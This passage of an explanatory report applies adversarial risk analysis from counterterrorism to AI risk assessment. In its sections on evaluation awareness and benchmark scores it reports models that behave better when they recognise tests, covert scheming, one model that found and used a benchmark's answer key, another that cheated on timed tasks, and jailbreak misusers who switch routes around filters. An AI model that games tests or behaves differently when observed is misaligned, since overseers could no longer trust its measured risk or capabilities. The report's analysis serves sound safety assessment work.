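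One weakness of the example is that the elite attackers could always have used B, with its 91% success rate, but did so in only 11 of 1,011 attacks. Attackers as well informed as Brown and Cox suppose would surely have switched earlier, unless B required far more resources. But the example still shows that a success rate from past attacks partly depends on who chose which route. The same could be true of a chatbot. If amateurs make most of the attempts with stolen accounts, the 5% success rate is a poor guide to what skilled people would achieve once the filter pushed them onto that route.

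### The dispute over terrorism risk

Risk analysts argued about this problem long before anyone applied PRA to language models. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used a large event tree to compare the risks of terrorists releasing each of 28 pathogens. Experts supplied probabilities for the terrorists' decisions, as they might for a valve failure.

A committee of the National Research Council reviewed the work and in 2008 advised the department not to base decisions on it until it had corrected the faults. Some of these were mathematical errors. The committee's more basic objection was that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input", so analysts should work out what terrorists would do from what they want and what they can see of the defences. *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*,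 a chapter of the committee's report, adds that the estimated probability of each terrorist decision in the department's tree did not depend on the damage the attack would do.

The committee also rejected how the tree handled repeated attacks. It argued that every assumption and value in the model would change after the first attack, so the earlier analysis would no longer apply.

DHS (2008) answered a draft of the report with a technical review and attached several documents, including a poll of risk and decision analysts by Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt. In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), Ezell, von Winterfeldt and other colleagues then defended the use of PRA. In a passage that Brown and Cox quote, they take it for granted that "all probabilities are conditional on our current state of knowledge", and see no fundamental difference in this respect between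 terrorism and natural or engineered hazards. On this view, an analyst who learns that a target has better defences simply reassesses the probability of an attack on it.

Brown and Cox reply that the attackers' knowledge matters too, and may include the analyst's results. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who has seen the ranking picks the third, because the defender will be ready for the top two and the bottom two probably won't work. Such a ranking is *self-defeating* because it leads the attacker to avoid the attacks ranked most likely.

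A ranking can also be *self-fulfilling*. If an attacker doesn't know which attack would work and copies the one experts rank as most likely to succeed, the experts will be right about the target. A randomly ordered list would have been equally accurate if the attacker had copied that instead. The experts might produce the same ranking whether or not the attacker follows it, so its accuracy depends on the attacker's decision rule, which the ranking doesn't include.

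An analyst who knows the response to a published estimate can allow for its effect. Suppose that publishing a probability p makes the true probability g(p). The estimate is then accurate only if p = g(p). If g(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p, the analyst can publish 40% and be right. But suppose an attacker strikes if the published figure is below 50% and does not strike otherwise. Publishing 30% then makes an attack certain and publishing 70% prevents it, so no published figure can be accurate.

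Keeping assessments secret would remove this problem, though the National Research Council's *The Critical Contribution of Risk Analysis to Risk Management* mentions that terrorists would like to discover American assessments. Secrecy would not stop attackers from studying the targets themselves, and Brown and Cox work out the consequences of this for a case with two targets.

Attackers can also choose when to attack. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker waits until the chance of success reaches some minimum. Suppose that chance changes daily and is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Someone who attacks once it is at least 20% will succeed 60% of the time, after waiting little more than a day on average. Someone who waits for at least 90% will succeed 95% of the time against the same defences, after about ten days on average. If a chatbot's filter varied this way,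 an assessor who tested it on randomly chosen days would find a success rate of 50%, which underestimates how often either attacker would succeed.

Neither side of the dispute is wholly right. Ezell and colleagues are correct that "the probability of an attack by route B if we harden route A" is an ordinary conditional probability. In the chatbot example, an expert who put that probability at 100% would have led the analyst to the right answer of 5. The mistake is to keep using the old shares after the defences have changed. The National Research Council also considered probability theory suited to the task, and recommended other models of terrorists' decisions in addition to event trees.

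But asking experts to reassess is difficult because there are too many cases to judge separately. Ten possible safeguards, each either present or absent, make 1,024 combinations, and the attackers might respond differently to each one. This is a good practical reason to calculate the responses from a model of the attackers' aims. Brown and Cox also cite research in which experts predicted the actions of foreign leaders and combatants slightly worse than random guessing would have. That is a serious problem for the department's method, though someone would also have to judge the attackers' aims in order to model them.

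### When reassessment is enough

Reassessment works when people respond slowly, when the assessor can see them respond, and when past responses help predict later ones. Suppose that after the new jailbreak filter, half of the remaining users of route A move to stolen accounts each year. After three months, 16% have moved and successes have risen from 1.8 to 2.3 a year. An assessor who updates the shares every quarter would never be far wrong. If everyone moved within a week, the same assessor would report 1.8 for most of the quarter while the true rate was 5.

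Jackson and colleagues describe most current AI risk models as snapshots of a likely attack against an assumed set of defences. In computer security, such snapshots often go out of date quickly, because an attack can last for hours, days or weeks while each side adjusts to the other, and both sides' methods change from month to month. Jackson and colleagues suggest either building these responses into the model, which requires many more uncertain numbers, or keeping the model simple and replacing it often. Experts at their workshop doubted that the people who build such models have the resources to keep up.

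Updating a risk estimate frequently doesn't help if the assessor can't see how attackers respond. A developer can count blocked jailbreaks, but may not notice when an attacker switches to a stolen account. It would see attempts fall sharply after it added a new filter, which would look like deterrence. If the first accident is a catastrophe, the assessor may have no chance to learn from it. Reassessment therefore suits phishing, where attacks are frequent and victims complain, much better than an attack with a pathogen.

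### What a recognised test hides

An AI model can also respond to the assessment itself. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises a share r of its tests and never fails in those, while in the rest it fails as often as in real use. Then:

observed failure rate = (1 − r) × true failure rate

If r is 0.8, the tests miss four-fifths of the risk. For example, if the hosting company's agent attempts a destructive action in 1% of risky tasks, but recognises 80% of the tests and behaves safely in those, the company would observe a rate of about 0.2%. Its event tree would then predict one loss of data every 500 years, when the true rate is one per century.

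Running more tests would make the company more confident in a wrong estimate. With 6 failures in 3,000 tests, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.09% to 0.44%, which excludes the true rate of 1%.

Dividing the observed failure rate by 1 − r, where r is the share of tests the model recognises, would correct it if r were known. The correction is a factor of 2 if r is 0.5 and a factor of 20 if r is 0.95, so even a rough estimate of the failure rate requires a good estimate of r. When the model passes every test, the correction has no effect because the observed rate is zero. The assessor should then count only the tests that the model did not recognise. If the model passes 300 tests but recognises 240 of them, the rule of three applies to the other 60 and gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 5% rather than 1%.

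A model that recognises a test need not behave perfectly in it, so the formula needs a second quantity. Let c be the share of failures that recognition prevents:

observed failure rate = (1 − r × c) × true failure rate

With r = 0.8 and c = 0.1, the tests hide only 8% of the risk. The value of c can also be negative. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model might behave badly because it realises that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. If recognition tripled the number of failures, c would be −2, and tests with r = 0.8 would show 2.6 times the true failure rate.

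*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap as the rate of a behaviour in tests minus its rate in real use. In its worked example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and a developer claims that it will scheme in less than 10% of real use. If the gap is −20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%, so the model exceeds the 10% limit that the test was meant to check, even though it passed the test.

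They also prove that an average score cannot reveal the gap. One model might always misbehave in settings that look like tests and never in settings that look like real use, while another misbehaves half the time in both. An evaluation that mixes the two settings equally gives both models a score of 50%, however many times the assessor runs it. To find the gap, the assessor has to score the two settings separately and compare them.

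Some conclusions hold even when the gap is large. A model that writes working malicious code in a test can write such code, whether or not it detected the test. Claims about how often a model does something are weaker, and a rate claimed to be below some limit may actually be above it. An event tree consists mostly of rates, so it is more exposed to this problem than a list of what a model can do.

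### How often models recognise tests

Li and colleagues, some of whom work at AISI, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions. Each model answered up to five questions about each record, such as whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally. The record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The researchers then calculated the probability that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen piece of real use, which is 0.5 for a model that guesses and 1 for a model that always scores tests higher.

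The results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each of the three families of closed models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the newest did best. But differences between models partly depend on the set-up. Questions that worked well for one model could be nearly useless for another, so each model was given a separate set. The choice of model used to produce the records of real use also explained about 11% of the variation in scores, although it should have explained none.

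If the scores for tests and for real use follow bell curves of equal width, a model with a score of 0.89 could recognise 67% of tests while mistaking 10% of real use for a test, or 28% of tests while mistaking 1% of real use. So the score does not mean that r is 89%. The researchers asked each model directly whether it was looking at a test, and a model that can answer this question may not make that distinction while working.

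Developers and outside testers have also measured how often models mention, unprompted, in their written reasoning that they may be in a test, and Li and colleagues cite several of these measurements. Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. Anthropic reported that the figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. In OpenAI's o3, reasoning about the evaluation itself emerged from training that aimed only to improve its capabilities, so developers can apparently produce this behaviour without meaning to.

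More recent figures are lower. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic's safety report on the model) says the model mentioned being in a test in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. Anthropic also found signs of test recognition in a model's internal representations in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and in 16% of a destructive coding test, but in less than 1% of real conversations.

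These percentages come from different models and different tests, so they do not show that awareness is falling. Comparing 9% with 26% also does not prove that models usually do not report what they detect, although Vishwarupe and colleagues read the figures that way. If r were 26% and the model never failed in a test it recognised, the true failure rate would be 1.35 times the observed rate. If r were 80%, it would be five times the observed rate. An assessor could probably tolerate the smaller error in an event tree whose other inputs are uncertain by a factor of ten.

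### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Less is known about c than about r. The best evidence that c can be large comes from experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research on models that sometimes act covertly. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, covert behaviour became more common when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, and less common when they inserted such reasoning. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, this is much stronger evidence than a correlation. In the same work, training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation, so some of the reduction may come from better recognition of tests.

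Other studies have found small effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reviews several. In one, Sheshadri and colleagues measured the "compliance gap", the difference between how often a model complies with requests when it thinks someone is observing it and when it does not. The gap exceeded 1% in only 5 of 25 models. In another, Knecht and colleagues found that a model's stating that it was being tested had little effect on its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that open models' ability to detect a test is only weakly related to changes in their behaviour, though it examined those changes in depth in just one model.

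These findings are compatible if c varies between behaviours. A model has no obvious reason to make fewer arithmetic mistakes in a test, but its training may well have taught it to refuse dangerous requests when someone seems to be checking. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* also cites evidence that models are more sensitive to tests of safety than to tests of capability. An assessor therefore shouldn't apply a value of c from one kind of failure to another, and should be most cautious about tests of deception. Nearly all of this research used English, so the values in other languages are even less certain.

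### Three scores for one model

A model's response to a test can also make its capabilities hard to measure. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised that it was working on BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark, and had then found and used the answer key. Part of its score therefore came from the answer key instead of its skill at research.

METR had a similar problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some of the tasks used to measure its *50% time horizon*. This is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that it is not how long the model can keep running. METR (2026) calculated the horizon under three scoring rules.

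| How METR scored attempts to cheat | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement. The confidence intervals account for chance variation under each rule but not for uncertainty about which rule to use. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating made the interval far wider because it removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, the most informative ones for a model this capable.

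How cheating should be scored depends on which branch of the event tree the score is for. A company that wants to know whether the model will finish a job should count cheating as failure, because the job remains undone. Someone assessing misuse wants to know what the model could do for a user determined to get results. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate that danger, because a model that cheated might have been able to succeed honestly. For the branch where an agent breaks its operator's rules, the most useful figure is how often the model cheats, which the time horizon does not measure.

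### Models, misusers, defenders and developers

Responses come from several sources, and each distorts an estimate differently. With AI models, assessors need to distinguish a response from a strategy. GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated projects far less often when AISI's instructions prohibited internet access, but an assessor can treat the wording as a condition in the tree and measure the attack rate under each version. AISI's work on sycophancy, mentioned by Vishwarupe and colleagues, found that this tendency to tell users what they want to hear differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether users phrased their input as a question. A model could show this difference without knowing about a test.

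A response is harder to handle when the model searches for new ways to reach its goal, so Wisakanto and colleagues describe a "time-varying failure surface" instead of a fixed failure probability. For example, a table of failure rates under known conditions would not have included the attack on Hugging Face.

People who misuse AI systems are the closest parallel to the terrorists in the earlier dispute. Their easiest response to miss is switching to another developer's model, because the harm then falls outside the scope of the assessment. If a developer blocks 100 dangerous users and 60 of them get equally good help from a rival, its own records show 100 fewer dangerous users, but the harm to the public has fallen by only 40%.

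Defenders also respond, sometimes for the worse. Suppose the hosting company improves its permission check, so that it misses 2.5% of destructive commands instead of 5%. The reviewer learns of this, relaxes, and misses 20% of what gets through instead of 10%. The company still has 2 × 0.025 × 0.20 = 0.01 harmful events a year. Brown and Cox describe a similar effect of government-backed terrorism insurance, which reduces owners' incentive to protect their power plants and pipelines. But a frightening estimate can also lead defenders to act. An accurate forecast of a wave of phishing may look wrong a year later because companies acted on it.

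Developers may train a model on the test prompts it fails, which can make a retest misleading. Suppose a model fails 50 of 1,000 prompts, and its developer trains it on those 50 until it passes all 1,000. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, but the rule applies only to prompts that the model hasn't been trained to pass. A fresh set of 1,000 prompts might still produce 40 failures. This can happen even when the developer acts in good faith and the model cannot recognise a test, so tests of evaluation awareness would not reveal the problem. The remedy is for someone outside the training team to hold back prompts that the developer never sees.

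### When the hazard model still serves

Assessors can still model AI failures as uncertain hazards, because many of them serve no goal of the model or of an attacker. Examples include inventing a court case or confusing two customers with similar names. If a hospital adds a second reader to catch the scans that a model misreads, the scans do not become harder to read in response. The hosting agent that deletes every table with "temp" in its name will do so both in tests and in real use. For failures like these, the assessor's main problems are the familiar ones of small samples and shared causes.

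Purpose is not always obvious, so it is better to check. Four comparisons can help an assessor to decide.

| What the assessor compares | Favours the hazard model | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rates in tests and in real use | About the same | Lower in tests |
| The same task with and without signs of a test | No change | Behaviour improves when the signs are present |
| Other branches before and after a new safeguard | Their frequencies stay the same | Attempts move to a weaker route |
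| Failures under close and loose supervision | Equally common | More common where nobody is looking |

The comparisons need enough data to be informative. If an agent fails in 10 of 1,000 real tasks and 2 of 1,000 similar tests, a gap this large in that direction would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, so the assessor should suspect that the tests understate the failure rate in real use. Three failures in 300 on each side would be weak evidence that the two rates match, because equal counts would still be quite common if the agent's true failure rate in real use were twice its rate in tests.

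These checks can miss a response. Comparing tests with real use works only if somebody notices the failures in real use, and a system that hides its mistakes from testers may also hide them from customers. An assessor can remove the signs of a test only if they know which signs the model relies on. If a safeguard has never changed, the assessor has no data on how people would respond to a change. An assessor who finds no response has better grounds for using a fixed rate, but should repeat the checks for each new version because awareness of tests can rise sharply during training.

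An assessor can classify each source of risk separately instead of classifying the whole system. The hosting company could use a fixed rate for its agent's misunderstandings and separately assess the risk that an attacker feeds the agent false instructions. How much care the attacker estimate needs depends on its share of the expected loss. If attackers account for 10% of the estimated loss and that part of the estimate is three times too low, the true total is 20% higher than the company's estimate. If they account for 90%, the same error makes the true total 2.8 times as high as the estimate.

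## Modelling the response instead of fixing a probability

When attackers account for much of the expected loss, an assessor needs to work out how they would respond to a safeguard. Several methods derive this response from assumptions about the attackers. Some require the defender to know exactly what an attacker wants, while others assume almost nothing and compensate by being more cautious.

An example from Brown and Cox is simple enough to try most of these methods on. An attacker can strike one of two port cities, with a 30% chance of success in city A and a 60% chance in city B. A successful attack on an undefended city kills 1 million people. The defender can either protect one city heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which cuts the deaths in either city to 200,000.

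A conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B, because that attack is more likely to succeed. Defending B heavily then saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the defences saves 0.6 × 800,000 = 480,000. The defender should therefore defend B heavily, provided that the attacker wants only a successful attack, regardless of how many people die, and learns nothing new before choosing.

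### Defender–attacker–defender models

Parnell and colleagues replace the fixed probability of each attack with a sequence of decisions. The defender moves first, for instance by stockpiling a vaccine. The attacker sees this and chooses an attack. The defender then responds with whatever the first move made possible, such as distributing the vaccine. The model still uses ordinary probabilities for matters of chance: whether the attack goes as planned, whether anyone detects it and how much harm it does.

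The analyst solves the model backward. For each combination of defence and attack, they find the defender's best final response. They then find the most attractive attack against each defence, and finally the defence that leaves the defender best off. The port example has no final response, so two steps are enough. If the attacker can see the defences and wants to kill as many people as possible, the expected deaths are:

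| Defence | Attack on A | Attack on B | Attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy at A | 30,000 | 600,000 | B |
| Heavy at B | 300,000 | 60,000 | A |
| Split | 60,000 | 120,000 | B |

The best defence is now to split protection between A and B, with 120,000 expected deaths. Protecting B heavily would move the attack to A and lead to 300,000 deaths, five times what the conventional analysis predicts. The probability of an attack on B is 100% in two rows and zero in the other, so no single probability would be right for all three defences.

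A model with all three moves can produce less obvious probabilities. In *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, Brown, Carlyle and Wood work through a case with three possible attacks. The best defence for a budget of 3 units limits their damage to 6, 8 and 7 units and also pays for two clean-up programmes. One programme reduces the damage from the second and third attacks by 1 unit each, and the other reduces the damage from the second attack by 2. If the defender puts half the available effort into each programme, the second and third attacks both do 6.5 units of damage, and the defender cannot get the worst case any lower.

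The attacker's best plan is to choose between the second and third attacks with a probability of 50% each. If the attacker chose the second attack 70% of the time, the defender could put everything into the programme that works best against it and reduce the average damage to 6.3. The 50% figures come from the calculation, so no expert had to supply them. The model slightly overstates the damage because it assumes the defender has to divide the clean-up effort before learning which attack has happened. A defender who could wait would limit the damage to 6.

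Brown and his co-authors say that more than 100 studies of vulnerable infrastructure motivated and validated their approach. Those studies are good evidence that analysts can use such models on real systems, but much weaker evidence that attackers behave as the models assume. Parnell and his co-authors said on Newswise that their version needs only a change of perspective, not a major research programme on adversaries, but analysts using it must still describe what the attacker wants.

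The National Research Council's answer to this problem was that if the model assumes the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible, and the attacker actually wants something else, the defender can only do better than predicted. This is true of the damage, since no other attack can exceed the maximum, but the defender may still have chosen the wrong defence. In the port example, an attacker who cares only about success would strike B even if it were heavily defended. Splitting would then lead to 120,000 deaths, as predicted, and protecting B to only 60,000.

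### Games with common knowledge

Sometimes the attacker has to choose without seeing the defences. Game theory looks for a pair of choices that neither side would want to change alone, known as a Nash equilibrium. If D(d, a) is the defender's expected utility from defence d and attack a, and A(d, a) is the attacker's, the pair (d\*, a\*) is an equilibrium when:

D(d\*, a\*) ≥ D(d, a\*) for every d, and A(d\*, a\*) ≥ A(d\*, a) for every a

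The port example has no equilibrium in which each side makes a definite choice. If the defender always splits, the attacker prefers B. The defender would then prefer to protect B heavily, which makes A more attractive to the attacker. In equilibrium, both sides choose at random. The defender protects B heavily 20% of the time and splits otherwise, and the attacker strikes A 20% of the time and B 80%. Expected deaths are 108,000, which is 12,000 fewer than when the attacker can see the defences.

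This solution depends on *common knowledge*: each side knows the other's options, aims and beliefs, and knows that the other has the same knowledge about it. The usual way to relax this is to give each player one of several "types", such as a well-funded attacker or one who is afraid of capture, and let only that player know which type it is. But the players must still agree on how likely each type is. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, call this unrealistic for terrorism, where both sides try to conceal what they know.

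### Adversarial risk analysis

Rios and Rios Insua prefer to advise only the defender. In *adversarial risk analysis*, the defender uses a probability distribution to describe their uncertainty about the attacker's aims and beliefs. The analyst draws one possible attacker from the distribution, works out that attacker's best choice, and repeats this many times. An attack's probability is the share of draws in which it is the best choice, and the defender uses these probabilities to choose a defence.

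In the port example, let t be the defender's probability that the attacker wants to maximise deaths, and 1 − t the probability that the attacker only wants to succeed. Both types can see the defences. If the defender protects B heavily, the first type strikes A and the second strikes B, so the expected deaths are:

300,000t + 60,000(1 − t) = 60,000 + 240,000t

Splitting leads to 120,000 deaths with either type, so the defender should split if t is above 25% and protect B otherwise. An intelligence service might be unable to say whether t is 40% or 80%, but it would not need to, because the defender should split in either case.

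Rios and Rios Insua use the example of deciding whether to put undercover marshals on all flights to prevent hijackings. On the defender's scale, where 100 is the best outcome, using marshals has an expected value of 80 − 8q and not using them has an expected value of 100 − 72q, where q is the probability that someone attempts a hijacking. Using marshals is the better choice if q exceeds 31%.

To estimate q, the defender must consider what the hijackers believe about the marshals, which depends on what they believe about the defender's aims, and so on without end. Rios and Rios Insua stop when the defender has no more information to add, use a distribution that expresses ignorance, and check whether the answer is sensitive to it.

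In this case the defender could have stopped the analysis at once. The defender gives an 80% chance that the attackers belong to the more sophisticated of two classes. If each quantity varies independently within the ranges given for that class, such attackers would attempt a hijacking about 60% of the time even if they were certain of meeting marshals, and 99% of the time if certain of meeting none. With that class alone, q is therefore at least 48%, well above the 31% at which marshals become worthwhile.

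Rios and Rios Insua also criticise a shortcut by Paté-Cornell and Seth Guikema, who made the probability of each attack proportional to the attacker's expected gain from it. Under this shortcut, an attacker in the port example who wants only to succeed would strike B two-thirds of the time and A one-third. Rios and Rios Insua object that a rational attacker would always choose the better option. They are right about an attacker who calculates perfectly, but the shortcut partly allows for the attacker's mistakes and for aims that the analyst has misjudged.

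A distribution over the attacker's aims can cover only aims the defender has thought of. *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences*, a study of ten US urban areas, therefore includes features of a target that matter to the attacker but are unknown to the defender. This keeps the model from rating a city as safe just because it scores low on the features the defender listed. But the defender then has to judge how important the unknown features might be, with little evidence.

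According to *Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games* (2025), analysts have used the method for problems including roadside bombs, piracy and cyber security, but it also takes a lot of computing time. Each analysis alternates between simulating the attacker's decision and optimising the defender's. With 10 defences, 20 attacks and 1,000 draws for each defence, the analyst must evaluate 200,000 cases. If every draw needs its own 1,000-draw forecast of what the attacker expects from the defender, the number rises to 200 million.

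### Comparing the methods

Merrick and Parnell (2011), in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, compared event trees, Bayesian networks, decision trees, game theory and several combinations of these on the same examples, in which a defender screens cargo containers for radioactive material. They found it difficult to judge directly how likely each attack is, particularly because attackers adapt to the screening. Adversarial risk analysis and models like Parnell's break that judgement into smaller ones about what the attacker wants and knows. They also show explicitly how risk changes when the defender changes the screening.

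The smaller judgements can still be wrong. Merrick and Parnell compare the methods' assumptions, inputs and results, which shows what each method requires of an analyst but not which best predicts what attackers will do.

PNNL, a US government laboratory, takes a firmer position on the detectors used in such screening. It argues that evaluating them properly requires assuming a competent adversary, who will choose the mix of methods that is hardest to detect. Suppose a detector finds 95% of bare radioactive sources but only 30% of those wrapped in lead. If nine in ten test sources are bare, it will find 88.5% of them overall. But a smuggler who knows about the weakness will use lead, and the detector will then have only a 30% chance of finding the source.

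*An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* (Gil and Parra-Arnau, 2019) compares adversarial risk analysis with standard game theory. Both methods are applied to a security agency's decision about whether to use software to pick out suspicious users of certain websites for its investigators. Adversarial risk analysis generally led to more cautious decisions about introducing the software. Gil and Parra-Arnau consider it the better method, despite the extra computation, because it does not assume common knowledge. That is a reasonable argument that the method is more realistic, but they tested both methods on a theoretical model and had no record of real suspects against which to check the results.

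### When the attacker can do research

Brown and Cox's main point concerns what attackers can learn before they act. Brown and Cox return to the attacker who wants only to succeed, and suppose that this attacker will learn from research whether an attack on B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case the attacker strikes B and succeeds. Otherwise the attacker turns to A, where an attack works 30% of the time.

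Protecting B heavily still saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives. Splitting now saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000, because it also helps when the attacker switches to A. Splitting is now the better defence, although both sides started with the same information and the original 30% and 60% haven't changed.

Research matters only if it can change the attacker's choice. If it moved B's chance of success to 40% or 80%, and A's to 25% or 35%, B would remain the better target in every case, so the defender would have no reason to learn the results.

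The attacker might also be able to find out whether each attack would work, and might prefer A if both would. This table gives the expected deaths in all three situations.

| What the attacker can find out | Chance of attack on A | Chance of attack on B | Deaths, heavy at B | Deaths, split | Deaths, heavy at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 0% | 100% | 60,000 | 120,000 | 600,000 |
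| Whether B would work | 40% | 60% | 180,000 | 144,000 | 612,000 |
| Whether each would work | 30% | 42% | 342,000 | 144,000 | 450,000 |

In the last row there is a 28% chance that neither attack would work, so the attacker stays at home. Brown and Cox conclude that better information for attackers can reduce the threat. It does reduce the number of attacks, but it also stops the attacker from wasting an attempt. Without any defences, expected deaths would be 720,000 in that row and 600,000 in the first. (Brown and Cox also list A's possible attack probabilities as 0.3, 0.4 and 1, but the last should be 0.)

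A defender who doesn't know which row applies has an *uncertainty set*, a collection of attack probabilities that are all consistent with what the defender knows. *Robust optimisation* chooses the defence whose worst result over the set is least bad:

choose d to minimise the largest value of L(d, p) for any p in the set

Here L is the expected loss, and p is a set of attack probabilities and the chance that each attack succeeds. Splitting the defences is the robust choice because its worst result is 144,000 deaths, compared with 342,000 for heavy defences at B and 612,000 for heavy defences at A.

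If the attacker turns out to have no useful research, splitting the defences leads to 60,000 more deaths than protecting B. A defender willing to put probabilities on the rows might not accept that. If only the first and second rows are possible, splitting leads to fewer expected deaths only when the second has a probability above 62.5%. If only the first and third are possible, the third needs a probability above about 23%. Under robust optimisation, the defender splits the defences however unlikely the better-informed attacker may be, as long as that attacker is in the set. The analyst therefore has to judge which attackers belong in the set, because one far-fetched attacker can decide the result.

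Banks and Anderson, in *Combining Game Theory and Risk Analysis in Counterterrorism*, show how much the decision rule can matter. They compared four US defences against a smallpox attack, using 100 sets of possible costs drawn from ranges based partly on experts' estimates. For each set, they found which defence minimised the worst cost and which minimised the expected cost. Calculating expected costs required attack probabilities, so they assumed, for example, a 95% chance of no attack if the government only stockpiled vaccine.

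| Defence | Best at limiting the worst cost | Best on expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpile vaccine | 9 | 96 |
| Also watch hospital records for outbreaks | 24 | 2 |
| Also vaccinate key workers | 26 | 0 |
| Vaccinate nearly everyone in advance | 41 | 2 |

Mass vaccination did best when the aim was to limit the worst cost, but it almost never did best on average. Banks and Anderson used rough figures to demonstrate the method, so neither column is a policy recommendation. The US government first planned to vaccinate everyone but eventually chose the third option, with very limited vaccination of emergency workers.

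### Simulating responses over time

A game usually gives the final result of a response but not how long it takes. An *agent-based simulation* follows many individual attackers and defenders through time. Each follows a few rules, such as "after three failures, try another method", and the analyst runs the simulation repeatedly to see what they do together. The agents need not be perfectly rational and can learn slowly or copy one another.

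The results depend heavily on the rules. Suppose a chatbot's new filter blocks a method that 80 people were using, and the analyst considers two rules for how they switch to another method. Under the first, each person who has not yet switched has a 2% chance of doing so each week. Under the second, people copy one another. Two people switch at the start, and each week about one more switches for every three who already have, though this rate falls as fewer people are left to switch.

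| Time since the new filter | Switched, each person decides alone | Switched, people copy one another |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 6 | 6 |
| 13 weeks | 18 | 46 |
| 26 weeks | 33 | 80 |

After a month, the developer could not tell the two rules apart by counting the people who had switched. It would have to find out how they learned about the new method, for example by watching the forums where jailbreaks circulate. An analyst without such evidence should run the simulation with both rules and report both results.

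A Bayesian network represents the same process with probabilities instead of individual agents, using a copy of each variable for every period. Suppose the network has four variables, such as the strength of the filter and the most popular method of attack. Each has three states and depends on three variables from the previous quarter. Each variable's probability table has 3³ = 27 rows with two free probabilities per row, so the four tables need 216 numbers.

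A model can use the same 216 numbers for any length of time if people always respond the same way. If the responses change every quarter, a two-year model needs 1,728. An agent-based simulation can need fewer numbers, but five types of attacker with eight characteristics each already require 40, and few of them are easy to measure. Neither method can predict a switch to a kind of attack that the analyst hasn't included.

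### Human misusers and AI systems as players

People who misuse AI systems fit these models fairly well. They often want something recognisable, such as money, and they can question a chatbot to learn what it refuses. The order of moves also fits. A developer adds safeguards before release, people probe them, and the developer then bans accounts and improves its filter. But a developer that publishes its AI model's weights loses the last move, because it cannot ban users or patch copies on other people's computers. An assessor of such a system should leave out the defender's final response.

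Misusers vary a great deal, which is a reason to model a distribution of attackers instead of one typical attacker. Suppose a filter misses 1% of dangerous prompts, and of 100 people who try to get past it, 90 give up after one refusal and 10 each try up to 50 different prompts. If the filter's misses are independent, then on average about 0.9 casual users and 4 persistent ones succeed. The persistent users are a tenth of the group but account for about four-fifths of the successes.

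| Safeguard | Successful misusers per 100 |
|---|---|
| Original filter | 4.9 |
| Filter that misses half as many prompts | 2.7 |
| Original filter, with a ban after five refusals | 1.4 |
| The same ban, but half of the persistent users open new accounts | 3.1 |

The ban is better than the improved filter if persistent users cannot evade the ban, and worse if half of them can. A single failure rate per prompt would not show this, so the developer needs to find out how often banned users return.

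The threat of detection may also have little effect on such people. In Gil and Parra-Arnau's model, a suspect gains b from acting undetected and loses l if caught, so acting is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below b/l. If the loss is four times the gain, a 25% chance of detection is enough to deter them. But the model assumes that nobody who is caught comes out ahead. Someone who risks only a free chatbot account may well come out ahead even if caught, and could keep trying even if detection were certain.

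A developer can use a red team to find the misusers' options. The National Research Council recommended this to the Department of Homeland Security as a relatively cheap way to learn what defenders have overlooked. It also warned that red teams reveal weaknesses without showing which defence to fund, so their findings are better used as inputs to a model than as a substitute for one.

It is less clear that an AI system can be modelled as a player, because a game needs players whose aims stay reasonably constant. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra almost stopped attacking open-source projects when its instructions prohibited internet access. An agent determined to attack would have had little reason to obey, unless it expected someone to notice. The results fit a failure rate that depends on the instructions better than they fit a fixed hostile goal. Similarly, many of the agents in the Hugging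 Face incident did not join the attack, so a game that gave them all the same aims would have predicted their behaviour badly.

Assuming that an AI system has no goals would be just as hard to justify. Adversarial risk analysis lets the assessor assign some probability to a system that acts strategically and the rest to one that merely makes mistakes. But ordinary tests may not reduce the probability that the system is strategic.

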